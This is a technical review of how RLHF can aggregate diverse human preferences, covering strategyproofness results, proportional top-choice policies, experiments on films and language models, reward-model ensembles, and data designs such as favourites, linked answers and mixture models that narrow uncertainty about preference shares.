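A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever do better by lying. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that treats all voters alike and can choose any alternative with certainty (reported in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022). Gibbard's version of strategyproofness requires that lying never raise a voter's expected utility, for any utilities that fit the voter's ranking. With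 three or more alternatives, P does not determine the result of a random dictatorship, so no rule that uses only P and meets Gibbard's other two conditions can be strategyproof. The bound-proportional policy is one such rule.

Brandt and colleagues replace expected utility with the assumption that a voter prefers whichever policy is more likely to return the better alternative. They prove that with four or more alternatives, no Condorcet-consistent rule is strategyproof under this assumption either, though one can be with three. Majority choice therefore conflicts with honest reporting as well as with proportionality.

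Wojtowicz and colleagues describe an exception for systems that choose between only two options at a time. With linear utilities, error-free answers and the same mix of evaluators for every question, an ordinary reward model that chooses each option with its Bradley–Terry probability gives everyone the same expected welfare as a random dictatorship. It is therefore strategyproof. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem because P does determine the shares when there are only two options.

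In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study individual evaluators, each of whom cares about the whole outcome. Each of the k evaluators has a reward function that is a weighted sum of known features, and all answer the same number of comparisons. They show that a single dishonest evaluator, by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about, can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. But they prove that a strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. When no reward is negative, a random dictatorship reaches that limit, because it chooses each evaluator's favourite policy with probability 1/k.

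The paper's own method leaves a small incentive to lie but produces a better outcome. It estimates each evaluator's feature weights separately, takes the median of each weight across evaluators, and chooses the policy with the best worst case given the uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose there are d features and k evaluators, each of whom answers n comparisons. If the available policies can vary every feature independently, what an evaluator can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). With honest answers, the loss in average reward is of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. Adding evaluators therefore helps only if each one answers many more comparisons.

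Kleine Buening and colleagues' method requires knowing who gave each answer, whereas Kim and colleagues' limit applies to pooled data. The two methods also protect against different threats. One exaggerated report barely moves Kleine Buening and colleagues' median, but a bloc of more than half of the evaluators can set the median if they all report the same weights. Under Kim and colleagues' bound-proportional policy, a group with 55% of the population can get its favourite chosen at most 78% of the time.

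## How have these methods performed in experiments?

To measure how proportional a policy is, we need to know the true share of people who rank each option first, which pooled comparisons do not reveal. Kim and colleagues therefore use populations whose preferences they know. They train a policy only on comparisons drawn from such a population, then score the policy against the known shares.

### Twenty films

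The film test uses rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, which Kim and colleagues extracted from the MovieLens 1M ratings. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 comparisons at random and used them to train RLHF, NLHF and the softmax family from the previous section. The softmax family moves from proportional choice towards majority choice as β increases. The table gives averages over the runs.

| Policy | Win rate against a uniform policy | Proportionality ratio α |
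|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.7784 | 0 |
| NLHF | 0.7768 | 0 |
| Softmax family, low β | 0.5987 | 0.4869 |
| Softmax family, high β | 0.7784 | 0 |

We could have predicted much of this table without an experiment. Unregularised RLHF always chooses the same film, so its ratio is zero if any other film has even one supporter. This film has the highest Borda score. The win rate against a uniform policy rises with the Borda score, so no policy can have a higher win rate than RLHF, apart from sampling error.

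The results for low β are more informative. A film with Borda score B has a win rate of (B + ½)/20 against a uniform policy, counting a film as tied with itself, so we can convert the win rates into average positions. On average, evaluators get a film they rank about 4.9th out of 20 under RLHF and about 8.5th under the nearly proportional policy. Under a uniform policy, it would be 10.5th. By this measure, the nearly proportional policy therefore does substantially worse than RLHF.

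Some of that loss in win rate may come from uncertainty about w and not from proportionality itself. Kim and colleagues have the complete rankings, so they could easily run a random dictatorship on the same films. Its ratio is 1 by definition, and its win rate would show how much is lost through exact proportionality when w is known.

The ratio of 0.49 is nearly twice the guarantee of 0.26, which we calculated earlier from the average bound of 0.1892. The guarantee assumes that some film's true share equals its upper bound. Since the policy's probabilities are roughly u_i / 3.8, a ratio of 0.49 means that every film's bound was at least about 1.8 times its true share, although the true shares may have been far from the edge of the exact feasible set.

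A uniform policy, which uses no data, is another useful comparison. It gives every film a probability of 0.05, so its ratio is 0.05 divided by the largest top-choice share. If that share were no more than about 10%, the uniform policy would be more proportional than the bound-proportional one. If it were 25%, the uniform policy's ratio would be only 0.20.

The true shares also depend on how the rankings were made. MovieLens users rate films from one to five stars, so anyone who rated all 20 films must have given at least four of them the same rating. A strict ranking needs a rule for breaking such ties, and that rule may decide which film counts as someone's favourite.

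### Gains from lying about films

In the same test, Kim and colleagues let the supporters of one film change their reported rankings to raise that film's probability as much as possible. They repeated this for each group, and the average gain was 5.5 percentage points for RLHF, 1.7 for NLHF and 0.09 for the softmax family at β = 1. The softmax family generally did better than both other methods for β up to 10.

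The gains from lying under RLHF were very uneven. Unregularised RLHF gives each film a probability of either 0 or 1, so a group that lies gains either 100 points or nothing. If all 20 films have supporters, an average gain of 5.5 points means that about one group per run could raise its film's probability from 0 to 1 by lying, while the others gained nothing.

The measured gains from manipulation are much smaller than the proven limit. In this test, the average group had 5% of the population, and the average bound for a group's favourite was 0.19. If a group with these values is honest, the bound-proportional policy chooses its favourite with a probability of about 5%. Under the limit from the previous section, lying could raise this to 17%, a gain of 12 points. The actual average gain was less than a tenth of a point, which suggests that, with many small groups, none can do much to lower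 its rivals' bounds. This is good evidence that the method is robust at low β, though only against one dishonest group at a time.

### Ten colours

The film test stores a separate number for every pair, which is impossible for a language model that can produce any text. Kim and colleagues tested the estimator for language models, which has a selector and a second training phase, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with about three billion parameters.

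Their simplest task asks for a favourite colour in ten different wordings, with ten colours as possible answers. They simulated 1,000 evaluators by drawing an average reward for each colour from a standard normal distribution and adding separate noise of the same size for each evaluator. They then trained the model on 10,000 comparisons and computed the probability it gave each colour.

At β = 0, the ratio averaged 0.0883 over the prompts. A model that picked colours uniformly at random would do better, with a ratio of at least 0.1, because each colour would have a probability of 0.1 and no colour's share can exceed 1.

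The result is also far below what the theory promises. With exact pairwise shares, the bound-proportional policy guarantees at least 2/M, or 0.2 for ten alternatives, whatever the population. For a typical population of this kind, the guarantee is higher still. If we set the ten rewards to the average values of ten ordered draws from a standard normal distribution, the share preferring colour i to colour j is

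P(i≻j) = Φ((r_i − r_j)/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The upper bounds then add up to about 1.95, which gives a guarantee of 0.51. The same calculation for 20 alternatives gives 0.35, close to the average of 0.34 in Kim and colleagues' own simulation, so it should be a reasonable guide.

The information missing from pairwise comparisons therefore can't explain the low ratio. Sampling error probably doesn't explain it either, because 10,000 comparisons average 222 for each of the 45 pairs when we combine the ten wordings. This makes the training the most likely cause.

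One possible cause is the loss function. In the second phase, Kim and colleagues minimise

Σ_i π_i log(π_i / π̂_i),

where π̂ is the target policy. If the model never chooses a colour, that colour adds nothing to the sum. Suppose the target gives all ten colours equal probability and the model drops one of them, spreading its probability evenly over the other nine. The loss rises only from 0 to log(10/9), about 0.11, while the proportionality ratio falls from its target value to zero. Reversing the roles of π and π̂ in the loss would make it infinite in this case. The ratio depends on the alternative that the policy neglects most, and this loss hardly penalises such neglect.

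Another possible cause is the penalty that keeps the policy close to the pretrained model. If that model seldom answers "brown", for instance, the penalty can keep the trained policy's rate of "brown" answers below the share of people who prefer brown.

### Two groups of readers

The larger language-model task uses 52,000 prompts from Alpaca-GPT4, a public collection of instructions. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI, write two responses to each prompt. In the *expertise* version, one response was written for an elementary-school pupil, and only a PhD student in the field could understand the other. In the *style* version, one response was friendly and funny and the other was unfriendly.

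In both versions, 80% of the simulated evaluators belong to the first group and 20% to the second, and each group prefers its own kind of response. The comparisons come directly from these percentages, so no person or model judged which response was better. After training, the researchers sampled responses from the small model and asked GPT-4.1 which of the two kinds each resembled more.

With only two kinds of response, the pairwise data determine w exactly, and the bound-proportional policy should have a ratio of 1. Kim and colleagues measured ratios of about 0.14 for expertise and 0.50 for style at β = 0. The shortfall must therefore come from the training or from how they measured the result.

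A ratio of 0.14 here means that the model produced either the smaller group's kind of response about 3% of the time instead of 20%, or the larger group's kind about 11% of the time instead of 80%. For style, the corresponding figures are 10% instead of 20%, or 40% instead of 80%.

Classifier errors could explain the expertise result only if they were very common. If the true output were exactly 80 to 20, GPT-4.1 would have to misclassify at least 86% of one group's responses to produce a ratio of 0.14. To explain the style result, it would have to misclassify half of one group's responses, which also seems unlikely because unfriendly text is usually easy to recognise.

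A subtler problem is that GPT-4.1, the classifier, has to label every answer as written either for a child or for a specialist, when most ordinary answers fall somewhere in between. If the small model produces many answers of middling difficulty, a slight tendency in one direction could make the output look very lopsided. A third option for answers that fit neither description would have shown how common they were.

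Training alone can also distort the shares. An earlier section showed that, with one comparison per prompt, the policy favours the majority too strongly when the selector puts nearly all its weight on the other response in the comparison. If the smaller group is the underrepresented one, selector weights of about 0.994 for expertise and 0.95 for style would produce the measured ratios, before accounting for the penalties.

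### A comparison with direct preference optimisation

Kim and colleagues compared their language-model method only with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a widely used form of RLHF that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They left out NLHF because it cannot learn from a fixed set of comparisons.

Before the paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Kim and colleagues reported a similar test on a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. That test included a third version, *informativeness*, and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead of GPT-4.1. It measured win rates against a reference policy.

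| Version of the task | Measure | β = 0 | β = 100 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Win rate | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | Ratio α | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Informativeness | Win rate | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| | Ratio α | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Style | Win rate | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| | Ratio α | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The method designed mainly to achieve proportionality did no better on it than DPO overall. It was slightly ahead on expertise, practically equal on informativeness and behind on style. Kim and colleagues describe the results as comparable to DPO's and as encouraging initial evidence that the method scales. They acknowledge that its two-phase training takes more computation.

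They conclude from this test that β effectively controls the trade-off between win rate and proportionality, but the results give little support for that. For a 60-to-40 split between two alternatives, the softmax formula with β = 100 gives the smaller group's response a probability of about one in 700 million, so the ratio should be practically zero. Unless the two groups were almost exactly equal in size, the trained models did not come close to their targets. Something else seems to have determined most of the outcome, perhaps the pretrained model and the penalty for moving away from it.

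Measuring the pretrained model's ratio would help settle this. If it was already near 0.75 for style, neither method changed it much. Further tests would take little compute, at least at the scale of the later experiments, where one pass through the data took an hour or less on a single graphics processor.

The language-model experiments therefore hardly test the theory itself. The two-group tasks involved no uncertainty about w for the method to handle, and in the colour task the trained policy fell well short of the one the theory recommends. The film test remains the best evidence that cautious use of the upper bounds works.

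### Ensembles of reward models

In their work on pairwise calibration, Halpern and colleagues look for a few reward functions whose weighted votes match the judges' split on every pair of responses. They tested this on four public data sets in which several judges compared each pair. The judges were people in three of the data sets and scoring models in the fourth, PersonalLLM. The last column of the table gives the calculated average majority that the same number of judges would produce by tossing fair coins.

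| Data set | Pairs | Judges per pair | Average majority | Average majority with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | 69% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | 62% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | about 72% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | about 65% |

Finding the best ensemble directly takes too much computation, so Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time. They train each new model to correct the errors of the existing ensemble, then recalculate all the weights. Suppose 70% of judges prefer the first of two responses. The first reward model ranks that response higher, so the ensemble predicts 100%, which is 30 percentage points too high. Training on this error pushes the second model to rank that response lower. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then reproduce the split exactly.

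On each data set, they trained eight reward models from fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B and tested them on held-out prompts. They compared the ensembles' mean squared error with that of an ideal single reward function, which always predicts the choice of the majority of judges. Since a single function can only predict 0% or 100%, its squared error on a pair is (1 − p)², where p is the majority's share. Ensembles of two to four models already had a lower error than this ideal function on all four data sets, and the improvement levelled off at around six models.

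The ideal function is a demanding standard in one respect, because it knows the majority's verdict on every test pair. In another respect it is easy to beat. Two exactly opposite reward functions with equal weights predict an even split on every pair, which requires no knowledge of the responses at all. Their squared error is (p − ½)², and

(1 − p)² − (p − ½)² = ¾ − p.

This uninformative ensemble therefore beats the ideal single function whenever the average majority is below 75%. In the table, the average is below 75% for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and only one point too high for PersonalLLM. Beating the ideal function is strong evidence of learning only on Reddit TL;DR, where the average majority is 84%. An ensemble that always predicts an even split would be a better standard for the other three datasets.

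The small number of judges makes the results even harder to interpret. On HelpSteer2, the average majority is barely larger than it would be if judges chose by coin toss, so much of the variation in the measured shares may be noise. On MultiPref, it is smaller than coin tosses would produce, perhaps because of ties or how the pairs were selected. On Reddit TL;DR and PersonalLLM, judges clearly agree more often than they would by chance.

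Halpern and colleagues also checked whether the models in an ensemble differ from one another. For each of 50 new prompts, they generated 100 responses and had every reward model rank them. The rankings differed considerably within each ensemble, though least on Reddit TL;DR. The models are therefore not near-copies, but this doesn't show that each one represents a real group of people, because the training rewards later models for disagreeing with earlier ones, and many different ensembles can match the same pairwise shares.

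Fazli and Alipour (2026), in *Proportional Representation in Artificial Intelligence*, also advocate small groups of reward functions that reproduce the annotators' pairwise preferences. They cite substantial improvements over any single deterministic reward model, which is the same baseline as before and has the same weakness when judges often disagree.

A test of first choices would be more relevant to estimating w, and PersonalLLM seems to contain the data for one. It has 263,256 pairs, exactly 28 for each of the 9,402 training prompts, and eight responses form 28 pairs. If all ten scoring models rated all eight responses, we know which one each model ranks first. Researchers could hide this information, fit an ensemble to the pooled comparisons, and check how often its members' favourites match the true shares. They could also run the bound-proportional policy on the same prompts and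 see which method gives the scoring models' favourites a fairer share.

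## What further data or assumptions would narrow the set?

The uncertainty about the top-choice shares w comes from the format of the data, so developers who are still collecting answers can reduce it by asking different questions. Those who only have pooled comparisons can narrow the set without collecting more data by adding assumptions about how preferences arise, though these assumptions can be wrong.

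### Asking for the favourite

The most direct way to narrow the set is to show each evaluator the full list and ask for one favourite. The share of evaluators who name film i estimates w_i, with a standard error of √(w_i(1 − w_i)/n) for n evaluators. In the population of 100, even unlimited comparisons only narrow A's share to between 30% and 55%. If 400 randomly chosen evaluators name their favourite and 30% of them choose A, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. Since the comparisons already rule out shares below 30%, combining them with this estimate puts A's share between 30% and about 34.5%.

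Kim and colleagues use pairwise data because full rankings are expensive to collect, but w depends only on each person's first choice. Their film experiment used 100,000 comparisons, which would require 200,000 showings. With the same number of showings, 10,000 people could each watch all 20 films and choose a favorite. The estimated share of first places for a film with a true share of 5% would then have a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, whereas the comparisons gave the average film an upper bound of 19% on its share.

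Choosing a favourite from 20 long responses is harder than choosing one from 20 film titles. An evaluator can compare two responses, keep the better one, compare it with the next, and so on, until the favourite remains after M − 1 comparisons. Developers can carry out a random dictatorship by drawing an evaluator at random, asking for these comparisons and returning the last winner, without estimating P or w. They can also collect many evaluators' favourites in advance and draw from the list.

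Mistakes accumulate in such a sequence. With 20 alternatives in random order and a 10% error rate per comparison, the true favourite survives only 40% of the time. A knockout tournament also takes 19 comparisons, but no alternative needs more than five wins to finish first, so the favourite survives 63% of the time.

Asking people to choose from the full list also helps protect their privacy. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, asks which facts about a person's ranking a researcher can learn from choices without learning anything else, and connects this to the data-minimisation rule in EU law. One choice from the full list reveals only the person's favourite. A fixed set of pairwise questions can guarantee finding the favourite only if it includes every pair, and then it reveals the person's complete ranking. With 20 films, there are so many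 possible rankings that a complete one could identify the person.

Some natural compromises between these two designs are impossible. For example, a researcher might want an unordered list of each person's three best products, leaving out any the person likes less than getting nothing. Kumar proves that when there are more than three products, no set of menus reveals exactly this list. Among shortlists that treat all products alike and never include a product while leaving out a better one, only the single favourite and the full set of acceptable products are possible. The same limit applies to a class of reward schemes in which people receive one of the products and honest reporting is always best for them.

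### Linking answers from the same person

A smaller change is to keep asking about pairs but record which answers came from the same person. The two populations of 90 from the second section have identical pairwise shares. Suppose every evaluator compares B with A and B with C, and the developers store each evaluator's two answers together.

| Answers about B | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
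| Prefers B to both A and C | 30 | 0 |
| Prefers B to A only | 0 | 30 |
| Prefers B to C only | 30 | 60 |
| Prefers B to neither | 30 | 0 |

A third of Population 1 prefers B to both rivals, and nobody in Population 2 does, so finding one such evaluator rules out Population 2. If the real population is Population 1, the chance that eight random evaluators include none is (2/3)⁸, about 4%. Sixteen linked answers, two from each of eight evaluators, are therefore usually enough to tell the populations apart, which even a million unlinked answers cannot do.

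With three films, two linked answers per person are enough to find w. With four, finding a film's supporters takes three answers from each person, one for each rival. Two linked answers still help, because they show what share of people would choose each film from any set of three. By the formula in the second section, the range of possible values for any film's share is then at most 25 percentage points wide.

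With four films a, b, c and d, Halpern and colleagues' construction from the second section gives one population in which a is the favourite of 25% and b of nobody, and another in which b is the favourite of 25% and a of nobody. To tell the two apart, we need three answers from the same person, giving the order of a and b, whether c is above or below them, and whether d is above or below them.

Developers can link a person's answers without knowing who the person is, by giving each session a random number and deleting it once they have computed the combined shares. The privacy risk grows with the number of answers per person, since a long record comes close to a complete ranking.

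### Repeating a question and allowing "no preference"

Repeated questions can separate mistakes from minority preferences, as an earlier section described. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out in general what repeats and abstentions reveal about a single pair of options. For each person, let m be the probability of choosing the first option minus the probability of choosing the second. The average of m is μ, and its variance across people is τ, which measures lasting disagreement. The share of responses in which the person would rather choose neither option but has to pick one is ρ. The paper assumes that people in this position toss a fair coin.

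Pooled answers determine only μ. The other two quantities can take any non-negative values with

ρ ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − ρ − μ².

A split of 55 to 45 gives μ = 0.10. If the population consisted of two firm camps, τ would be 0.99 and ρ would be 0. If everyone wavered in the same way, τ and ρ would both be 0. The split could also come from a population in which 90% have no preference and the other 10% all prefer the first option.

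Repeated questions reveal τ, because

τ = 2 × (disagreement rate between two people − disagreement rate between one person's two answers).

With a 55-to-45 split, two people disagree 49.5% of the time. If each person has a fixed preference, their own answers to a repeated question never disagree, so τ is 0.99. If everyone instead wavers with the same 55-to-45 odds, one person's two answers also disagree 49.5% of the time, so τ is 0. The formula for τ assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their tendencies, so someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it will seem to have firmer views than they do. Adding a "no preference" button measures ρ directly.

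Suppose τ and ρ are each at least 0.1 away from a chosen threshold, and developers want to know with 95% confidence whether each is above its threshold. For one pair, the proven guarantee requires about 61,300 single answers, 15,300 repeated pairs of answers and 960 answers with the abstain button. In simulations, 512 single answers and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds were enough, but the simulated data fitted the model exactly.

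Interpreting w as shares of people requires that people have firm preferences. These measurements test that assumption but don't determine w. In both populations of 90, τ is 8/9 and ρ is 0 for every pair, so repeating the questions would not distinguish the two populations. Distinguishing them requires linked answers about different pairs.

### Linked answers and average reward

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use linked answers for a different goal, finding the policy with the highest average reward. They divide users into types, each with its own reward function, and assume that every type answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities. They prove that anonymous comparisons do not reveal how the alternatives rank by average reward, extending the result of Siththaranjan and colleagues to any continuous model of how people answer.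 Direct preference optimisation (DPO), like other forms of RLHF, instead ranks alternatives by Borda count, so the choice of comparisons affects its result. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. Changing how often each answer option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda order for 306 of the questions and the top option for 136.

Their *direct alignment* methods train the policy straight from the answers, and what these can achieve depends on the data. With two comparisons from each person, an approximate correction is possible. Let Δ_u be the difference in reward between two responses for type u, and Δ̄ its average over types. DPO in effect treats the average of σ(Δ_u) as σ(Δ̄), although σ is curved. A better approximation is

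average of σ(Δ_u) ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) · Var(Δ_u).

To estimate the variance, Shirali and colleagues train a model on linked answers to predict how likely one person is to give a particular pair of answers. When both comparisons are the same, the model gives the average of σ(Δ_u)². Subtracting the square of the average of σ(Δ_u) gives the variance of the choice probabilities, which is a quarter of Saravanan and colleagues' τ. Dividing that variance by σ′(Δ̄)² gives an approximation of Var(Δ_u) that is best when types differ only moderately. In a simulation with three types, the correction brought the policy closer to the best one, and it worked best when it was stronger than the theory recommends.

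The richest data set in their analysis has an answer from every type on every comparison. Suppose there are K equally common types. Then

P(all prefer the first response) / P(all prefer the second) = exp(K·Δ̄),

because each type contributes a factor of exp(Δ_u). Developers can therefore learn the average difference in reward from the unanimous comparisons alone. A method that does this is *consistent*, meaning that it finds the best policy with unlimited data.

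The method also discards most of the answers. If ten types split evenly and independently, they agree on only 2 comparisons in 1,024, so 52,000 comparisons would yield about 100 usable ones. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any consistent loss function that depends on the responses only through the policy and the reference model must ignore every comparison with disagreement. The method also relies on people making mistakes. If two types disagreed and never made errors, their answers would never be unanimous.

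Developers can avoid the conflict by training one reward model per type, averaging the models' rewards, and relabeling the data with the average. This method uses every answer, but developers must know each annotator's type and train and store several models.

In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types who preferred different lengths of text, learning from unanimous answers raised DPO's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the researchers redrew the three answers for each comparison until all types agreed. If the types were evenly split, one unanimous label would take 12 answers on average, so collecting these labels from human annotators could be expensive.

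### Choosing among three responses

Linking answers from the same person is impossible if each person answers only once. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that, under strong assumptions, a single choice among three responses can replace linked answers. The paper assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as relevance and style, with weights β that vary from user to user. The aim is to find the distribution of these weights, f(β), from an unlimited number of users.

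With two responses whose features differ by d, the share who prefer the first is

½ + ∫ [σ(β·d) − ½] f(β) dβ.

The bracket changes sign when β does, so users with opposite weights cancel out. If half of the users have weights β and the other half −β, every comparison splits evenly, however strongly they disagree. In general, the data determine only how much more common each β is than −β. A population with 60% at β and 40% at −β splits the same way on every comparison as one with 20% at β and 80% indifferent.

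A third response breaks the symmetry. Suppose responses differ in one feature, formality, with values 1, 0 and −1. If everyone is indifferent, a third of users choose the middle response. If half have a weight of 2 and half −2, only

1 / (1 + e² + e^(−2)) ≈ 12%

choose it. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues, which proves that one choice from three or more responses per user determines the whole distribution of β. The theorem requires four conditions besides unlimited users:

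- Reward is linear, and choices follow the logit formula, which extends Bradley–Terry to larger menus.
- The features vary continuously in every direction around zero.
- A user's weights are independent of the prompts and responses that user sees.
- Extreme weights are sufficiently rare.

Without these conditions, triples can leave a film's share uncertain by 25 percentage points for a fixed list of four films and arbitrary rankings, as in the example with a, b, c and d. The independence condition fails easily in practice. Developers can assign prompts to paid annotators at random, but people who use a chatbot write their own prompts, and those who ask for jokes probably like humour more than most.

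To test the idea, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and used one answer per user. Their method, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating how likely each user is to belong to each type and training a separate model for each type. For the opposite personalities, using choices among three options instead of two raised the accuracy of the best-matching model from 51.5% to 58.4% and from 55.0% to 58.4%. For the third personality, accuracy fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. When the true types were given and data was plentiful, accuracy was 71% to 77%. The results support the theory only modestly, especially since a choice among three also provides more information per user.

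Another way to find β is to collect many answers from each user. Each person must make at least as many independent comparisons as there are features, and the theory assumes we know that person's exact choice probabilities. This is practical for three or four features but not for the thousands in a typical reward model.

### One set of rewards for everyone

Developers who cannot collect new data can get a precise answer by assuming more. The Bradley–Terry model becomes a random utility model if evaluator utilities are r_i + g_i, where each g_i is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. If S is the sum of exp(r_j) over all alternatives, the share who rank i first is

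w_i = ∫ exp(r_i − t) · exp(−S·exp(−t)) dt = exp(r_i)/S.

The integrand is the density for alternative i having utility t while all the others have lower utility. The rewards therefore determine a single vector w.

For the population of 100, these are the 46%, 40% and 14% shares that regularised RLHF produced in the first section, so the model gets even the most common favourite wrong. The model's shares and the true shares are both in the feasible set, and the comparisons give no reason to prefer the model's.

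When three alternatives tie on every pair, the model gives each a third of first places, though the data allow any one of them to have up to half. If two of the three are nearly identical responses and half of the evaluators prefer the other one, the model underestimates that response's share of first places by 17 percentage points. The error comes from assuming that how much an evaluator likes each response is drawn independently, since someone who particularly likes one response will also like its near-duplicate.

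Sometimes the model's answer contradicts the data. In the cyclic population from the first section, 70% prefer A to B, so at most 30% can rank B first, but the fitted rewards put that share at 35%. Comparing the answer with the upper bounds takes almost no work and would catch this error, but not the errors in the other two examples, where the answers lie within the bounds.

### Several hidden types

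A more flexible assumption is that the population consists of a few types, each with its own Bradley–Terry rewards. The usual model for complete rankings is *Plackett–Luce*, which draws alternatives one at a time without replacement. An alternative's chance of being drawn next is its strength θ divided by the total strength of those that remain. If the strengths of each type add up to one, θ_i is the share of that type who rank i first. For types with population shares v_k,

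w_i = Σ_k v_k θ_i^(k).

*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlinked pairwise shares determine a two-type model with at least five alternatives, except for a set of populations with probability zero under any smooth distribution of the parameters. Statisticians call this *generic identifiability*. With M alternatives, a two-type model has 2M − 1 unknowns, so five alternatives give nine unknowns and ten equations, while four give seven unknowns and only six equations. The theorem requires exact data on every pair, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) states, but with language models nearly all pairs are missing.

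The exceptions include an important case. If two equal types have exactly opposite rewards, every pair splits evenly, just as with β and −β. Exact symmetry is unlikely, but near-symmetry also causes trouble. Suppose the types make up 51% and 49% of the population. Every pairwise share is then

0.49 + 0.02·σ(r_i − r_j),

which lies between 49% and 51% however extreme the types are. With 10,000 answers per pair, the standard error is half a point, so the data would barely show that the types exist. Estimates from such a model are thus least reliable for an evenly polarised population, where knowing w matters most.

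Richer answers make the types easier to find. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, study data in which some people rank their top l₁ alternatives and others rank a given set of l₂. They prove that such data cannot identify k types for all parameter values if l₁ + l₂ ≤ 2k − 1. Two types become identifiable if people report

- their top three in order,
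- their top two in order, combined with pairwise comparisons,
- their choices from sets of two, three and four, or
- rankings of four alternatives.

Even complete rankings may not be enough to find the types. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that k types are not identifiable in general from complete rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer alternatives. The paper points out that a well-known study of an Irish election fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates, well within this limit, so quite different blocs might fit equally well. It also proves that with M ≥ 6 alternatives, up to ⌊(M − 2)/2⌋! types are generically identifiable, which is 24 types for ten alternatives.

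It is possible to find w without identifying the types, however. Complete rankings give w directly, even when many sets of types fit them. Favourites alone also give w, although favourites combined with pairwise comparisons do not meet Zhao and Xia's condition for identifying two types. A developer who needs only top-choice shares can avoid assuming hidden types by asking people for their favourites.

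### Group labels

If developers know which group each answer came from, they can compute an upper bound within each group and add the bounds up:

w_i ≤ Σ_g v_g · min_(j≠i) P_g(i≻j),

where v_g is the group's share of the population and P_g its pairwise shares. This bound is never higher than u_i, because each group can have a different strongest rival for i.

Suppose 50 of the 100 evaluators are younger and 50 are older. Of the younger ones, 20 rank the films A, B, C; 10 rank them B, A, C; and 20 rank them C, A, B. The corresponding numbers for the older ones are 10, 35 and 5.

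| Film | Range without labels | Range with labels | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30–55% | 30–45% | 30% |
| B | 20–45% | 30–45% | 45% |
| C | 0–25% | 10–25% | 25% |

The bounds now add up to 1.15 instead of 1.25, so the bound-proportional policy's guarantee rises from 0.80 to 0.87. The evaluators within a group do not have to agree. With unlimited data, an irrelevant label leaves the ranges unchanged, but with limited data, more groups mean fewer answers per group and wider margins of error. The labels that predict preferences best may also be the most sensitive, such as religion or political views.

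Other methods use groups to train separate models. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) sorts users into groups, learns a reward function for each and maximises the reward of the worst-off group. PAL (Chen et al., 2024) represents different viewpoints with the ideal point model mentioned earlier. Kim et al. object that such methods generally assume the groups are known. Methods that infer the groups, such as EM-DPO, do not need group labels, but they need several answers per person or questions that satisfy conditions like those above.

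The worst-off group is also hard to define from comparisons. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves its Bradley–Terry probabilities the same but can change which group seems worst off. Suppose group 1 has rewards of 2 for response a and 0 for b, and group 2 has 0 for a and 1 for b. If we add 5 to group 1's rewards, the lowest reward is 0 for a and 1 for b, so b is better for the worst-off group. If we add 5 to group 2's rewards, the lowest is 2 for a and 0 for b, so a is better. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this problem.

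Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest *regret*, the difference between the reward a group gets and the most it could get. Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change its regret. They tested the approach on simulated annotators from four countries, based on opinion polls, with 32 questions per annotator. The highest regret of any group was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. The separate models were hardly more accurate than a single one, at 73.5% on average against 73.0%, and models trained with the true country labels reached only 74.0%. Neither regret nor the worst-off group's reward depends on group size, so policies chosen by either measure can give a group of 2% as much influence as one of 60%.

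### Testing an assumption with a few favourites

A small survey of favourites can test any assumption that predicts w. For the population of 100, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 46% rank A first. If 100 randomly chosen evaluators name their favourite, about 30 will choose A, which is more than three standard errors below the prediction. The same test works for hidden types.

Developers of language models can run the survey on a sample of prompts, with perhaps five responses to each so that annotators can read them all. They should include prompts on which the pairwise answers split almost evenly, because such splits can occur when annotators waver, when they form two opposed camps, or when the responses are nearly identical. The models above predict very different top-choice shares in these cases, and collecting a few hundred favourites per prompt would usually show which model is closest.
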